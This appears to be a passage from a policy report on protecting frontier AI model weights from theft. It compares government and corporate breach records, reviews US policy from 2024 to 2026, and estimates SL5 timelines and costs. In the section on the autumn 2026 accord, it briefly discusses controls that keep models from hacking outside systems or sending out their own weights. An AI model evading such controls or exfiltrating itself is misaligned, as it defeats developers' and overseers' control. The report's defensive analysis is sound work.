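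Inspectors need standards to check security measures against. Mitch and colleagues compared the 126 measures in RAND's SL2 to SL4 benchmarks with five existing sets of security standards and guidance. They found no detailed standard for several measures specific to AI, including limits on the rate of output and monitoring of how people and programs use the weights. An official could therefore inspect a developer's shielded room today but would have no agreed test for its output limits.

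### What governments have lost

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel department, discovered that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people, along with 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. American officials blamed China. The files included completed SF-86 forms, which list an applicant's relatives, debts and foreign contacts. The Task Force models its private vetting on the same form. The department's inspector general had warned the year before that several of its systems lacked valid security approval, and had suggested shutting them down.

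The theft matters for partnership because a government that vetted the 40 or 80 people able to take a developer's weights would also create a file of their names and weaknesses. That file would be nearly as valuable as a member of staff to a foreign service choosing whom to bribe or threaten, and the developer couldn't protect it.

That department kept its records on ordinary office networks, but the CIA lost its hacking tools from an isolated one. A software engineer there copied them in 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing them in 2017. The agency's internal reviewers could only estimate that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Thirty-four terabytes is enough for 34 copies of the trillion-parameter model in the earlier examples. The reviewers found that staff shared administrators' passwords and that the agency neither controlled removable drives effectively nor monitored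 users on the network. They admitted that the agency might still not know about the theft if the engineer had quietly given the files to another state.

The NSA has had similar failures. Prosecutors said that one of its contractors, Harold Martin, took home about 50 terabytes of data over two decades. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing tools that specialists widely attribute to the NSA. In 2017 North Korean and Russian attackers used one of them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two outbreaks that damaged computers around the world. Undisclosed flaws that an agency stores for use in exercises can do great harm if they leak.

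Routine audits are also discouraging. A US law, FISMA, requires inspectors general to rate each agency's security programme every year on a five-level scale, on which Level 4 normally counts as effective. According to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation ‘Mostly Ineffective’*, 18 of 23 large agencies fell short in 2021 and 15 did in 2022. NASA was still at Level 3 for fiscal 2025, according to its inspector general's *Evaluation of NASA’s Information Security Program* (2025). The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general rated it Level 4 for the same year, but found weaknesses in preventing data loss and managing suppliers. Those two areas matter more than almost any others for protecting weights, so even an "effective" rating is only modest reassurance.

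According to MeriTalk's *Tracking Federal Cybersecurity Highlights From 2025* (2025), the software supplier BeyondTrust disclosed in December 2024 that Chinese state hackers had obtained a key for its remote support service and used it to reach Treasury Department workstations and some unclassified documents. The hackers got in through a private company's product, but the Treasury had chosen to give that product access to its machines.

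### An AI model inside classified systems

Evidence about classified systems is rare, but in 2026 Anthropic and US intelligence agencies used the company's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in highly sensitive government systems. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official said the model found some within hours, but added that this didn't mean the model could have exploited them in that time.

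Senator Mark Warner had made a much stronger claim at a hearing, saying that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to the head of the NSA. Both accounts are second-hand, and neither explains what access the model had at the start. Starting a model inside an isolated network tests something different from making it break in. Even the milder account suggests that the government's most secret systems have flaws a capable attacker could find quickly.

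The test also complicates the premise that governments have what companies lack, because a company supplied a tool that found flaws in the government's own classified systems. Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA then lost access to the model during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

An outage in November 2026 is weaker evidence. *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026) reports that the NSA's classified internal network went offline after what the agency called routine maintenance. Clayton, who is also director of national intelligence, denied that it was an attack and said that both government institutions and companies were updating old systems with known weaknesses. The outage suggests that classified networks also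 run on ageing software, though an outage doesn't itself reveal secrets.

### What companies have lost

In 2023, hackers linked to China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign proof of a customer's identity. They used it to forge logins and read email at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary's. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and industry specialists, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul.

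The board found that Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the process caused a major outage, and had not yet automated it, so the old key still worked two years later. A developer under commercial pressure could make the same choice about the keys that decrypt its weights, whereas RAND's SL5 benchmark gives priority to security. The board also found that Microsoft couldn't establish how the hackers got the key. Microsoft learned about the intrusion from the State Department, whose security staff had noticed unusual access to their email.

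Google responded to its own intrusion more thoroughly. In January 2010 it announced that attackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property, and that at least 20 other large companies had been targets. Google then spent years building a system, called BeyondCorp, that doesn't trust people just because they are on the office network. Each request to an internal service has to come from a known user on a known device in good condition, wherever that person is working. Google also gave its employees physical security keys, and in 2018 it said it had found no successful phishing of their work accounts since.

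Linwei Ding's thefts at Google show the limit of security that checks identity and device. He was a known user with legitimate access, so those checks were unlikely to stop him.

### Why counting breaches misleads

Security Boulevard's *GAO Urges Action to Address Critical Cybersecurity Challenges Facing U.S* (2024) reports that federal agencies recorded over 30,000 security incidents in fiscal 2022. A lost laptop adds as much to that total as the theft of a personnel database, so comparing incident counts is a poor way to judge whether governments or technology companies protect assets better.

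Government agencies and AI companies also disclose different amounts about their security. Government auditors regularly publish criticism of agencies, whereas no public auditor rates AI developers. Suppose, as an invented example, that an agency suffers 10 thefts, notices 8 and publishes all 8, while a company suffers 20, notices 10 and announces 4. Outsiders would count 8 thefts at the agency and 4 at the company, though the company had twice as many. A bias in this direction is realistic for companies that no law requires to report theft of trade secrets.

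Openness varies within government too. *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026), from the Office of Inspector General at the Defense Department (now called DoW), is a public notice with no findings or rating. It says that the underlying advisory doesn't fully represent the department's overall result. Civilian agencies with less sensitive information publish more, so the public record over-represents the government's weaker networks.

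The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, has made 4,310 cybersecurity recommendations since 2010, of which 515 (12 per cent) were still open in August 2025. That share is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that agencies are diligent or that they leave the hardest jobs until last.

Breach records also depend on how hard attackers try. Foreign services probably try harder to get into the NSA than into almost any company, so the NSA might suffer a theft and still be better protected than a company that nobody had tried to rob. The personnel department's office network is a poor guide to how the government guards its most secret files, so classified networks are a fairer comparison for a weight enclave.

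Insiders carried out most of the large thefts from those networks that have become public. That may be because isolation keeps outsiders from taking data in bulk, or because successful outsiders never get caught, as the CIA's reviewers feared. Isolation did not keep outsiders' software out in 2008, when an infected flash drive put a foreign intelligence service's program on the US military's classified and unclassified networks.

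### Comparisons on equal terms

A few events have exposed governments and companies to the same attacker at the same time. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, which makes network management software. Around 18,000 organisations installed the update, and the attackers went further into about nine federal agencies and 100 companies. They chose those victims, so the totals don't show who was better defended. Who detected the attack is more informative. The government's monitoring missed it for months, and FireEye, a private security firm, discovered it after the attackers stole from FireEye itself. In the Microsoft case, a government department caught what the company had missed.

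CISA's long exercises come closer to a controlled test. Its team attacked both the civilian agency and an unnamed operator of critical infrastructure, got deep into both networks, and reported on both in 2024. The civilian agency took over two weeks to install an available fix after CISA told it about the vulnerability. At the operator, managers had put off dealing with a weakness that their own security staff had identified. Both organisations had trouble acting on what they knew, which is at least as much a management problem as a technical one. The tests can't establish which kind of institution protects assets better, because they covered only one of each and neither was a frontier developer.

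The agencies that ran the Mythos test on classified systems could now make a better comparison by running it on a developer's protected network, with the same model, starting access and number of hours. They would count the flaws found and, more importantly, time how long the government and the developer each took to notice the intrusion and repair the damage. The government would have to agree to share its results with the developer, at least in summary. If both failed badly, that would also be useful to know before anyone built a facility assuming that one of them already knew how to run it.

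### What would carry over to an AI data centre

The breaches don't suggest that handing weights to the government would by itself make them safer. They are consistent with an arrangement where an agency investigates, inspects and attacks while the developer operates the systems. Some government practices would fit this arrangement better than others.

| Practice | Where it fits | Where it doesn't |
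|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Warning executives that a state has made weights a priority | Detailed reports that the engineers who need them may not read |
| Counterintelligence | Investigating people at any site, since the methods don't depend on the technology | Long surveillance of someone who could take the weights in a day |
| Attack exercises | Sites that only run finished models, where a result stays valid for longer | Research networks whose software changes every day |
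| High-grade encryption | The few links between sites | The very large number of links between chips |
| Official accreditation | Walls, doors, shielding and guards | Code that staff approve after the inspector has left |

The misfits arise because officials approve a classified system at a particular moment and expect it to change slowly afterwards, whereas a training cluster gets new code daily and new chips every year or two. Requiring approval for every change would stop the research and cause expensive idle time, and annual approvals would quickly go out of date. Agencies could instead approve the developer's process for making changes and spot-check changes without notice, though this would be new to many of them.

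Governments should also adopt some company practices. The CIA apparently placed a great deal of trust in users once they were inside its isolated network, an approach that Google abandoned after 2010. It is tempting to be careless behind an air gap. A sealed AI site should therefore check the user and device behind every request as though the network were open to the internet, and should record what they do.

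Large cloud companies already combine government and commercial security practices. Amazon has run an isolated cloud region for US intelligence agencies since 2014, where its own engineers follow the government's security rules. This shows that a commercial operator can run a large data centre behind an air gap for years and satisfy government inspectors. It is weaker evidence that the same approach would work for model weights, because the agencies pay for the inconvenience and their staff are used to it. A successful theft from such a site would also be secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever had to withstand an OC5 operation.

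## What developers have asked for and what governments have given, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, developers and governments have both moved towards an arrangement in which agencies investigate, inspect and attack while the developer runs its own systems. They have done so mostly in documents that bind neither side.

### The 2024 memorandum

In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. He told intelligence agencies to treat foreign operations against the American AI industry as a top-tier priority and to give developers timely information about hackers and spies. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an annotated copy in a database of AI laws and policies, notes that the document applies mainly to government and not to private companies. This was a light form of partnership, since a developer could ignore a warning without breaking any rule.

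Biden left office less than three months later. When President Trump replaced the memorandum in 2026, his staff complained of "ideological mandates" and reliance on single suppliers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. They did not object there to helping developers with security, and the replacement lists more forms of help.

### What the companies wanted in March 2025

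In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among those that replied, according to Just Security.

Anthropic (2025) sent its submission on 6 March. A summary, *Anthropic's Recommendations to OSTP for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, lists these requests on developers' security:

- classified and unclassified channels for threat intelligence, similar to the centres through which critical industries such as banking exchange warnings
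- systematic collaboration between developers and intelligence agencies, including those of the Five Eyes (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand)
- a top priority for intelligence on rivals' AI development, partly to give strategic warning
- faster security clearances for people in the industry
- new NIST security standards for the clusters that train and run models
- work on confidential computing to protect models

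All six requests call for government action, and Anthropic doesn't promise in any of them to reach a particular security level, admit inspectors or let agencies attack its network. Faster clearances wouldn't help staff who aren't US citizens. The requests are still well chosen, because several are for things a company can't buy.

These requests would take very different amounts of time to meet. When it announced the submission, Anthropic expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, by late 2026 or early 2027. An agency could open a channel for warnings well before then, but standards and new chip features were much less likely to be ready by then.

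OpenAI (2025) replied a week after Anthropic. The requests reported in the press were mostly about selling to the government. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that OpenAI wanted agencies to get new AI systems up to 12 months sooner and to work more closely with it on models for national security. The American Bazaar reported that OpenAI also suggested a possible temporary waiver from FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies, and a faster route to approval. OpenAI also wanted to train models on classified data for tasks with no commercial market.

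These requests would bring OpenAI's engineers into contact with classified systems, which might teach them about protecting weights, but a waiver removes a security check. OpenAI could still have been concerned about theft, since a company can ask for customers and for protection in separate conversations.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, also replied, and its *FMF Response* (2025) described its work as developing best practices with the help of its member companies. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, went further and urged the government to work with industry to raise security requirements for AI developers and data centres, so that adversaries couldn't steal from them or interfere with them.

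A requirement would also have eased the competitive pressure that keeps any one company from paying for SL5. None of Anthropic's six requests would have placed the same burden on its competitors.

### The Action Plan and NIST's first draft

Trump published the Action Plan in July 2025. It called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, in a passage about sites for the military and the intelligence agencies. It also proposed a centre for sharing information about threats to AI, similar to the first item on Anthropic's list. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the recommendations reflected its submission. The company had an interest in claiming influence, and the overlap doesn't show that its submission caused the recommendations.

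The standards work produced its first draft a year later, in July 2026, when Guo and Tomlinson published NIST's SP 800-239 in response to the plan's call. They compare AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has a security overlay, and look for threats that the older guidance does not cover. They divide a data centre into four zones, for computing, storage, access and management, and analyse how each differs from its equivalent in a supercomputer.

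The draft is groundwork for a standard. Public comment closed on 25 September 2026, and NIST still has to finish the analysis and write guidelines from it. Those guidelines will cover only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related project. The supply chain alone accounts for nine of the 43 controls in the SL5 Task Force's draft, so a large part of SL5 is outside the scope of the NIST document.

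The draft also describes a different kind of site from an SL5 facility, whose network has no outside connection. In Guo and Tomlinson's reference design, storage systems often fetch data from outside and may share models with other organisations. This fairly describes a commercial data centre, and securing such sites better would make theft harder for many attackers. But a developer could follow NIST's eventual guidelines, which are voluntary for companies, and remain far from SL5.

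### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists protecting American intellectual property from theft among its aims. None of its operative sections, however, assigns an agency to protect developers' weights. Those sections cover the defence of government networks, the prosecution of people who hack with AI, and a clearinghouse where agencies and companies find and fix software flaws together. The clearinghouse might help developers indirectly by leaving attackers with fewer secret flaws to exploit.

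The part of the order that most directly concerns developers covers the access they give the government. The NSA's director decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Trump asked for cybersecurity and insider-risk protections during that access, which is sensible because every outside group that can use a model has to be monitored.

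Thirty days before release is late for protecting weights, because a developer may keep a model for months before it plans any release. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues for helping developers secure models that nobody outside the company has used yet. Those are the models a rival state would gain most from stealing.

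Trump also stated that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers on two Anthropic models, which "went dark worldwide" for 18 days (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). This gave developers reason to question whether their dealings with the government would stay voluntary.

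### The offer to "willing" companies

Section 4 of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is the closest the US government has come to offering what SL5 advocates want. Trump signed the memorandum, which replaced Biden's, on 5 June.

In section 4(c), Trump gave four officials 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The officials were the heads of the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence, and the director of the NSA, working through its AI Security Center. They must develop the partnerships, but what these contain is optional, because the list of help begins with "may include".

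| Help on the list | What it could add towards SL5 | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | A warning that a state has made the weights a priority | Whether engineers without clearances could receive it |
| Joint "AI red-team exercises" | Attacks on the developer's network by people who know how states operate | The phrase often means probing a model for harmful behaviour, which wouldn't test the network |
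| Help with vetting staff | Checks against secret records for the few people who can reach the weights | How to treat non-citizens, and what an agency may tell the employer |
| Joint security research that companies can't do alone | Work on tamper protection, or on detecting hostile data | Which projects, and who pays |
| Better physical and cyber security for data centres | Expert advice on shielding, guards and alarms | Whether an official would inspect and approve a developer's building |
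| Technical support like that for defence suppliers | A working relationship with the NSA | Whether the support would go beyond the existing services |

The support in the last row is more limited than it appears. The NSA already gives defence contractors free services, such as blocking known malicious internet addresses and checking their internet-facing systems for weaknesses. Those services would help protect a developer's office network, where many break-ins start, but would do little for a weight enclave with no internet connection.

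Under section 4(c) of the memorandum, agencies only help companies that want help, and nobody in government becomes responsible if a state steals the weights anyway. Press summaries made the offer sound stronger. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, described the memo as ordering agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. LexBlog's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a lawyers' reading, is closer to the text, calling the effort voluntary and stressing the research that companies can't undertake alone.

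In Section 4(b), Trump gave his science adviser and his budget director 90 days, until 3 September, to write a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough computing power. He wanted it to include new AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements" and a test range for national security uses.

These facilities are for the agencies' own work. The section doesn't give developers a place to train or keep their best unreleased models, as the full-scale sites in Nevo's plan would. The facilities do resemble his small pilots, since both would run finished models for government clients. If the government built one to SL5's rules, its engineers could learn how much work a sealed site can do before anyone built a larger one.

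Both sections depend on Congress, because agencies can't spend money it hasn't appropriated. Trump made the facilities, and the memorandum as a whole, subject to that limit. It matters much less for briefings, since analysts who already study foreign intelligence services can write one more report within their present budgets, while a high-security data centre needs its own funding. The memorandum also gives companies no legal right to this help, so a developer that asked for vetting and got no answer couldn't sue.

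### Other parts of the memorandum that affect weights

Section 4(e) responds quite directly to Anthropic's 2025 submission. It instructs the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI technologies that threaten the US. This could produce strategic warning, but the section covers the technologies rivals build, not an intelligence service's plans to steal from an American company.

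Other provisions could make weights harder to protect. Trump ordered agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. Hardware-bound weights give a developer that power, because its key service lets it withhold the key. To comply, an agency would need its own copy of the key or control of the service that issues it. The developer would then have to trust the agency's staff and systems as much as its own.

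Section 4(f) sets up exchanges for agencies to share models and data across several separate networks. If developers' weights end up in those exchanges, there will be more copies to guard. The memorandum doesn't require developers to contribute their best models, and agencies may well need only smaller ones.

The memorandum also combines help with the threat of lost business. Agencies must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Two experts single out this rule in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year, and sharing threat intelligence is one of the permitted reasons. A company in dispute with the Pentagon, as Anthropic was in 2026, might therefore keep its briefings after losing its contracts, but only while an official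 kept approving the exception.

The NSA and its partners also had 120 days to draft baseline security practices for the government's most critical AI systems. These practices might be the memorandum's most useful product for developers, because the agencies drafting them know how states attack classified networks. Trump's instructions imply that the practices will be published after a White House review.

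### After 3 October

Neither the agencies nor any developer appears to have announced a section 4(c) partnership by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a developer has little reason to reveal to foreign intelligence services which agency is testing its defences, and Trump had also ordered a classified annex to the memorandum. The agencies did give some public help. In September, the NSA, FBI and CISA issued a warning about distillation, a threat that section 4(c) names, though any company could read it without becoming a partner.

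Cooperation has gone further where the government is the customer. In May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. The agreements will show whether developers can work under the government's security rules for one kind of use, but they do not change the developers' own research networks.

By the autumn the White House was concentrating on a different danger, models that break into other people's systems. On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* describes its four layers:

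1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and keep them from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitments at length. They concern how models behave and include no promise about theft of weights. The two subjects overlap a little, because a model that can't reach outside systems can't send out its own weights, and an auditor who examines a developer's controls could examine its enclave too. Auditors with that access would need the same vetting as staff.

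The accord does show that these companies will accept outside checks and deadlines. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for a board committee to review compliance by then. The accord isn't legally binding and nobody has seen the results yet, but the companies set deadlines within about two months of signing. No similar deadlines exist for protecting weights.

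Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to coordinate his AI policy. It has 120 days to make recommendations (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, 2026). Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) counts the 120 days from the first official meeting on 15 October, which would make the deadline 12 February 2027. Counted from the force's creation, the deadline would be 1 February.

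The Force's central priority is incident reporting. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system through which developers give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards). A developer that noticed a theft of weights could then report it, and the government could warn the others, but an undetected theft would go unreported. Clayton, who chairs the Force, told an interviewer that it was considering making reports mandatory, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

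Clayton has called state-sponsored espionage a reality for AI companies, Asianet Newsable reported. The committees he described deal with reporting and response, critical infrastructure, and law enforcement and accountability. Any of them might cover weight security, but none has it as its main task. On 30 November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat developers' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. Under section 4(c) it is still a business decision, because a company can decline.

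In December Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, thought it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government was stealing American model weights. He suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that the newly elected Congress could make companies protect their weights from theft before they train more powerful models. He expects support from both parties, but Congress would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a presidential veto.

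Such a law would have to specify which attacker the weights must withstand. Requiring security against an OC5 operation would stop training, because no developer can currently comply. Developers could meet a requirement to withstand an ordinary criminal group without addressing Wiblin's worry about China. A law could avoid both results by requiring a lower level of security now and a higher one at a later date, with government help in the meantime.

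### Britain

Britain matters here because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and American agencies can't easily vet people who live there. In January 2025, the British government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity. It applies to AI systems in general, and following it would not prepare a company for a top-tier state attacker.

In November 2026 Britain's commitments became a little more specific. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* describes a declaration under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains in which Britain and Japan also take part. The declaration's signatories agreed to strengthen safeguards against the theft of sensitive AI technology that could give a military or intelligence advantage, and to form working groups on weaknesses in the supply chain. Granting Anthropic's request for regular work with the Five Eyes agencies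 would go further, because a British service could then help vet a developer's London staff, whereas Section 4(c) names only American agencies.

### How much of the need the offer covers

The American offer comes closest to the SL5 proposals on help with people and information. Nevo's plan and section 4(c) of the memorandum both include threat intelligence, test attacks and vetting. Vetting is also what the SL5 Task Force most doubts companies can manage alone. If the agencies interpreted the list generously, a developer could get most of the help of this kind that the proposals describe. Nevo wanted test attacks every quarter, but the memorandum sets no frequency.

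The gap is much wider for buildings and chips. The published text contains no plan for a site where a private developer could keep its best model, and no instruction to release the anti-tamper technology that the government has kept to itself. "Joint security research" could cover that technology if an agency chose to include it. Buildings and chips also take the longest to prepare, so the government is offering the least help in the areas where a late start does the most harm.

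Apart from questions of money and authority, the government's offer has the same weakness as the developers' requests, because neither commits developers to a particular level of security. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that SL5 would probably need the national security community's assistance. The president offered some four months later, but neither side has said in public what the assistance should achieve or by when.

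A voluntary scheme also protects only the companies that join. As an invented example, suppose five developers have equally good models, and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of losing its weights over two years, or 10 per cent with government help. The chance that at least one developer loses its weights is 67 per cent if none accepts help, 53 per cent if three do, and 41 per cent if all five do. Two refusals therefore remove nearly half the benefit. They would remove more if the attacker could tell who had refused, because it would concentrate on those two.

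## Estimates of the years and the money

The harm from a late start depends on how long SL5 takes to prepare, and estimates range from "today" to five years. The estimates measure different things, so the table includes the conditions attached to each.

| Date | Who | Estimate | What it counts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | RAND's interim report, as Ladish cites it | As long as five years | Some of the research and development for SL5 | "Might", for the slowest items |
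| February 2024 | Ladish | About a third of an AI company's budget | Reaching SL5 | A guess that he did not consider well calibrated |
| May 2025 | Thiergart | Three years, "ideally shorter" | The option of deploying SL5 | Industry and government work together; she thought it had to happen in one to two years |
| 2025 | Nevo | Two to three years | A government programme to create that option | Two White House offices coordinate the agencies |
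| 2025 | Nevo | Tens of billions of dollars | Full-scale SL5 sites that the government owns | Pilots succeed first |
| March 2026 | *SL5 Standard for AI Security* | 2028 or 2029 | Readiness for SL5 | Slow items start now; activation takes up to six months more |
| August 2026 | RAND | Possible "today" | SL5 sites that only run finished models | Fixed software and few connections; detailed design still to come |

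### Where the five years came from

The five-year figure has changed in meaning as it was repeated. In his talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish cited the 2023 interim version of RAND's weights report for the view that some of the research and development might take as long as five years. He said he didn't know enough to judge this estimate and would love it to be wrong. An automated summary below the talk shortened this to "Achieving Level 5 security could take 5 years".

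SecurityWeek took the five-year figure from RAND's final 2024 report and applied it to deploying the necessary measures, such as hardware that keeps weights encrypted. RAND had offered the figure only as an example, and wrote in its conclusion only that some of the efforts "may require years to implement". Five years is therefore a rough upper estimate for the slowest work and a poor forecast of when a particular company could reach SL5.

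### Why the estimates differ

The estimates disagree much less when each is counted from its own starting date. Five years from 2023 ends in 2028, Thiergart's three years end in May 2028, Nevo's two to three years end in 2027 or 2028, and the SL5 Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029. But this agreement is weak evidence because the estimates aren't independent. Nevo led the RAND report, the Task Force took its definition of SL5 from that report, and Thiergart was speaking as the Task Force's co-leader.

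Some of the dates are also closer to targets than forecasts. Thiergart told her audience that human-level AI might be less than two years away, and that seems to be why she wanted SL5 in one to two years. She did not calculate how long the work would take. According to her 2026 profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the goal is 2028 and her team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers.

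Most of the dates mark when a developer could choose SL5, and it would begin operating at that level later. The Institute for Security and Technology allows three to six months for activation. A developer that finished preparing in December 2029 and immediately chose SL5 might not be operating at that level until June 2030.

RAND's "today" refers to a much smaller project, a site that only runs finished models and that engineers have not yet designed in detail. Nevo's estimate of tens of billions is for sites large enough to be useful to frontier developers.

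### A critical path from January 2027

The earliest finishing date depends on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order. If a developer and a government started work in January 2027, they would need an approved building, vetted staff, chips with the features that SL5 requires, and tested software.

Public sources give a duration in months for only one of these, and only for an ordinary building. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) lists a single-storey data centre in Abilene with an estimated cost of $6.3 billion. The builders planned to take about 14 months, from March 2026 to May 2027.

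Estimates for the other tasks are vague. The Task Force says chip security features take "years to develop", and Thiergart calls US clearances too slow without giving a number. The table below therefore relies mostly on assumptions, which readers with better information can replace.

| Task | Time | Basis | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose and design a site, and get the plans approved | 6 months | Assumed | June 2027 |
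| Construct the building | 14 months | The Abilene plan | August 2028 |
| Test the shielding and approve the rooms | 3 months | Assumed | November 2028 |
| Vet about 80 people who could take the weights | 8 months | Assumed | August 2027 |
| Write, test and sign the enclave software | 12 months | Assumed; Anthropic took about eight months in 2026 to get from a plan for isolated environments to prototypes | December 2027 |
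| Agree requirements with a chip maker | 3 months | Assumed | March 2027 |
| Design, manufacture and deliver the chips | 3 years | Assumed; the Task Force says only "years" | March 2030 |

The completion date depends on when the chips arrive. Work on the site has to be done in sequence, but vetting, software and chip design can all begin alongside it in January 2027. The building would determine the completion date only if the chips arrived within 20 months of the agreement on requirements.

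On these assumptions, vetting would finish 15 months before the site was ready, so faster clearances wouldn't bring SL5 sooner. Several proposals include faster clearances, which would still help a developer tighten security at its existing sites. The Task Force also allows provisional access during vetting if the developer adds other safeguards, which gives the schedule more slack.

The Task Force's target looks attainable for the site but tight for the chips, which would arrive three months after the end of 2029. On the same assumptions, a chip maker that had started in 2025, when the Task Force began work, could deliver in 2028. The approved software would also need testing on the new chips, which would push the date past March 2030 unless the manufacturer supplied samples several months early.

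A developer in a hurry could open the site in late 2028 with commercial chips, but up to 11 of the Standard's 43 controls would then be unmet or only partly met. The developer could compensate by running only a few large programs that its engineers had checked for leaks, and by keeping people away from the servers. The site would be much more secure than an ordinary data centre, but the weights would be more exposed to anyone who got to the hardware.

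### What could push the date back

Nevo's plan would take longer because it puts a pilot before the full-scale site. Suppose the feasibility study takes the first six months, the pilot takes as long to build and approve as the site in the table, and engineers then run it for six months. If they designed the full-scale site during that trial and built it afterwards, it would be ready in October 2030. Starting construction when the pilot opened would save six months, but the builders might have to redo work if the pilot exposed a mistake. Nevo's estimate of two to three years therefore fits the research, advice and pilots better than it fits the full-scale sites.

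Converting an existing building might make a pilot quicker. But IAPS, a think tank that consulted 21 security experts, warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that including security features from the start is simpler and cheaper, and sometimes necessary. The feasibility study would have to establish which of an existing building's problems money could fix.

Getting electricity could also delay the rest of the project. The Abilene building is the tenth on the south side of an already developed site, so its 14 months probably don't include bringing in power for the first time. According to IFP, GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, has reportedly sold all it can make until after 2030. A new site that depended on those turbines would wait longer for power than for chips.

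The government could avoid some of this delay by building where power is already available. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared power supplies at 17 Energy Department sites, two private data centres and three retired power plants. Most had moderate potential. The highest-ranked were Stargate and Pantex, both in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri. Pantex also has armed guards and fences, because the US assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons there.

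Even the fastest schedule may be too slow for the models that SL5 is meant to protect. The Task Force cites OpenAI's expectation that it will have automated AI researchers by 2028, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target. If work started in January 2027, the staff and software would be ready by that date, but the building would need another five months of construction.

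Thiergart thinks there isn't time to move the supply chain to the US or to work only with American citizens. She would drop these requirements, which are the slowest to meet, and compensate with other safeguards. This would shorten the overall timeline only if developers could also find a substitute for new chips.

### The money in proportion

"Tens of billions" could mean $20 billion or $90 billion. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend roughly $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). A cost of $30 billion would be about 4 per cent of that, or 1.4 per cent a year if spread over three years, and $90 billion would be about 12 per cent.

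Other estimates give similar proportions. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, puts 2026 spending by America's biggest technology companies at about $670 billion, and spending by companies and governments worldwide at almost $1 trillion. The industry could therefore afford the sites. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which have some of the weights most worth stealing, aren't among those four companies and would find $30 billion much harder to raise.

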